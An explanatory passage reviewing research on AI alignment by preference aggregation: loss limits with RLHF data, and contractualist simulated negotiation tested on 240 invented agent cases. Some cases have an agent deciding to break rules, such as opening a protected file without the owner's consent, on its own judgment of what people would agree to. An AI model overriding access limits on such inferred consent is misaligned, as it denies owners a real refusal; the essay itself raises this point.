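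| 5% | 52.5% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 100% | 100% |

Allowing small losses does little to weaken the veto of someone who disagrees with everyone else when there is only one decision to make. If the system made many decisions, it could let Victor win the ones he cared about most, and a small limit on losses would then be less restrictive.

Another version of the proposal permits larger losses when the public gains more. It requires that

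(1 − γ) × each person's loss ≤ γ × the average gain,

where γ represents how public-spirited people are. If γ is zero, nobody may lose. In the example, the average gain is 98% of Victor's loss, because it includes his own loss. With γ at 0.50, the model may still give A only half the time. With γ at 0.51, it may always give A. It would be hard to defend a choice between 0.50 and 0.51, even though it decides the outcome here.

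Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider limiting how much everybody else may lose by including one person. This reduces the person's weight, whereas a limit on that person's own losses increases it. The formula doesn't distinguish between spite and need, so a limit that might help deal with Victor could also reduce the weight of someone who needs a wheelchair ramp, since including them can also leave others worse off.

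To see how many people would lose in practice, the researchers used data on real choices about kidney transplants, food donations, self-driving-car dilemmas and answers from language models. Some of the 2,387 people in the language-model data did worse than under random choice when the model maximized total welfare, as did some under standard RLHF and under the rule that gives everyone an equal chance of deciding. Limits on harm kept everyone's losses within the chosen level, but average welfare fell as the limits became stricter. Most of this decline came from protecting a small number of people.

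These results come from calculations, not from a model that served those people. The researchers estimated how much each person cared about 15 features of the answers, in some cases from as few as 20 choices, which is very little evidence for 15 numbers. Some of the people whose protection seemed to require giving up so much may have had ordinary preferences that the method estimated badly.

### Simulated agreement

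A system could instead try to work out what the people affected would agree to. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) base this proposal on contractualism, the view that we should treat people according to agreements they would make under suitable conditions. Real negotiation is often too slow, so the system could simulate a negotiation, consider what would happen if everybody followed the same policy, or apply an existing rule. It would use the more demanding methods when a case was unusual or the stakes were high.

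Suppose a town bans noise after 10 p.m., but someone holding a New Year's Eve party has invited all the affected neighbours, and they have agreed to the noise. The ban exists to protect those neighbours, so a system that followed the ban's purpose could permit the party.

Levine and colleagues suggest measuring an agreement by the product of everyone's gains, as Nash did, and subtracting the cost of working it out. Subtracting this cost loses one of the main advantages of Nash's rule, which is that the scale of a person's utilities doesn't affect the result. If we multiply one person's utilities by ten, the product becomes ten times as large but the cost stays the same, so the system would spend more effort on the decision although nobody's preferences had changed. The gains also depend on what would happen without cooperation, so Alice could benefit from her threat here as well. The researchers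 present the formula as only one possible version of their idea.

They tested several language models on 240 invented cases that an AI agent might face. In one, the agent had to decide whether to open a protected file when it couldn't contact the owner. In half the cases, breaking a rule would slightly benefit only the rule-breaker. In the other half, it would benefit everyone involved, including the person the rule normally protects. The first kind was easy for the models and the second was harder.

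| What the prompt asked for | Accuracy on easy cases | Accuracy on hard cases | Amount of text generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple judgment | Nearly perfect | Noticeably lower | Very little |
| Apply the relevant rules | Nearly perfect | Low | Little |
| Simulate a negotiation | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect | The most |
| Choose between rules and negotiation first | Nearly perfect | High | In between |

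The researchers had set the correct answers themselves, based on what they thought a negotiation would produce, so it is unsurprising that simulating one worked so well. The experiment shows that the models could follow this kind of reasoning, but not that real people would accept the results.

A simulated agreement also gives nobody a chance to refuse. If the owner of the file hates people opening it without permission, and the agent knows this, the no-loss rule would forbid the agent to open it. In a simulation, his objection matters only if the agent predicts it and gives it enough weight. Levine and colleagues include real negotiation among their methods and think it especially important in new situations that affect many people. When the agent can reach the owner, it should ask him.
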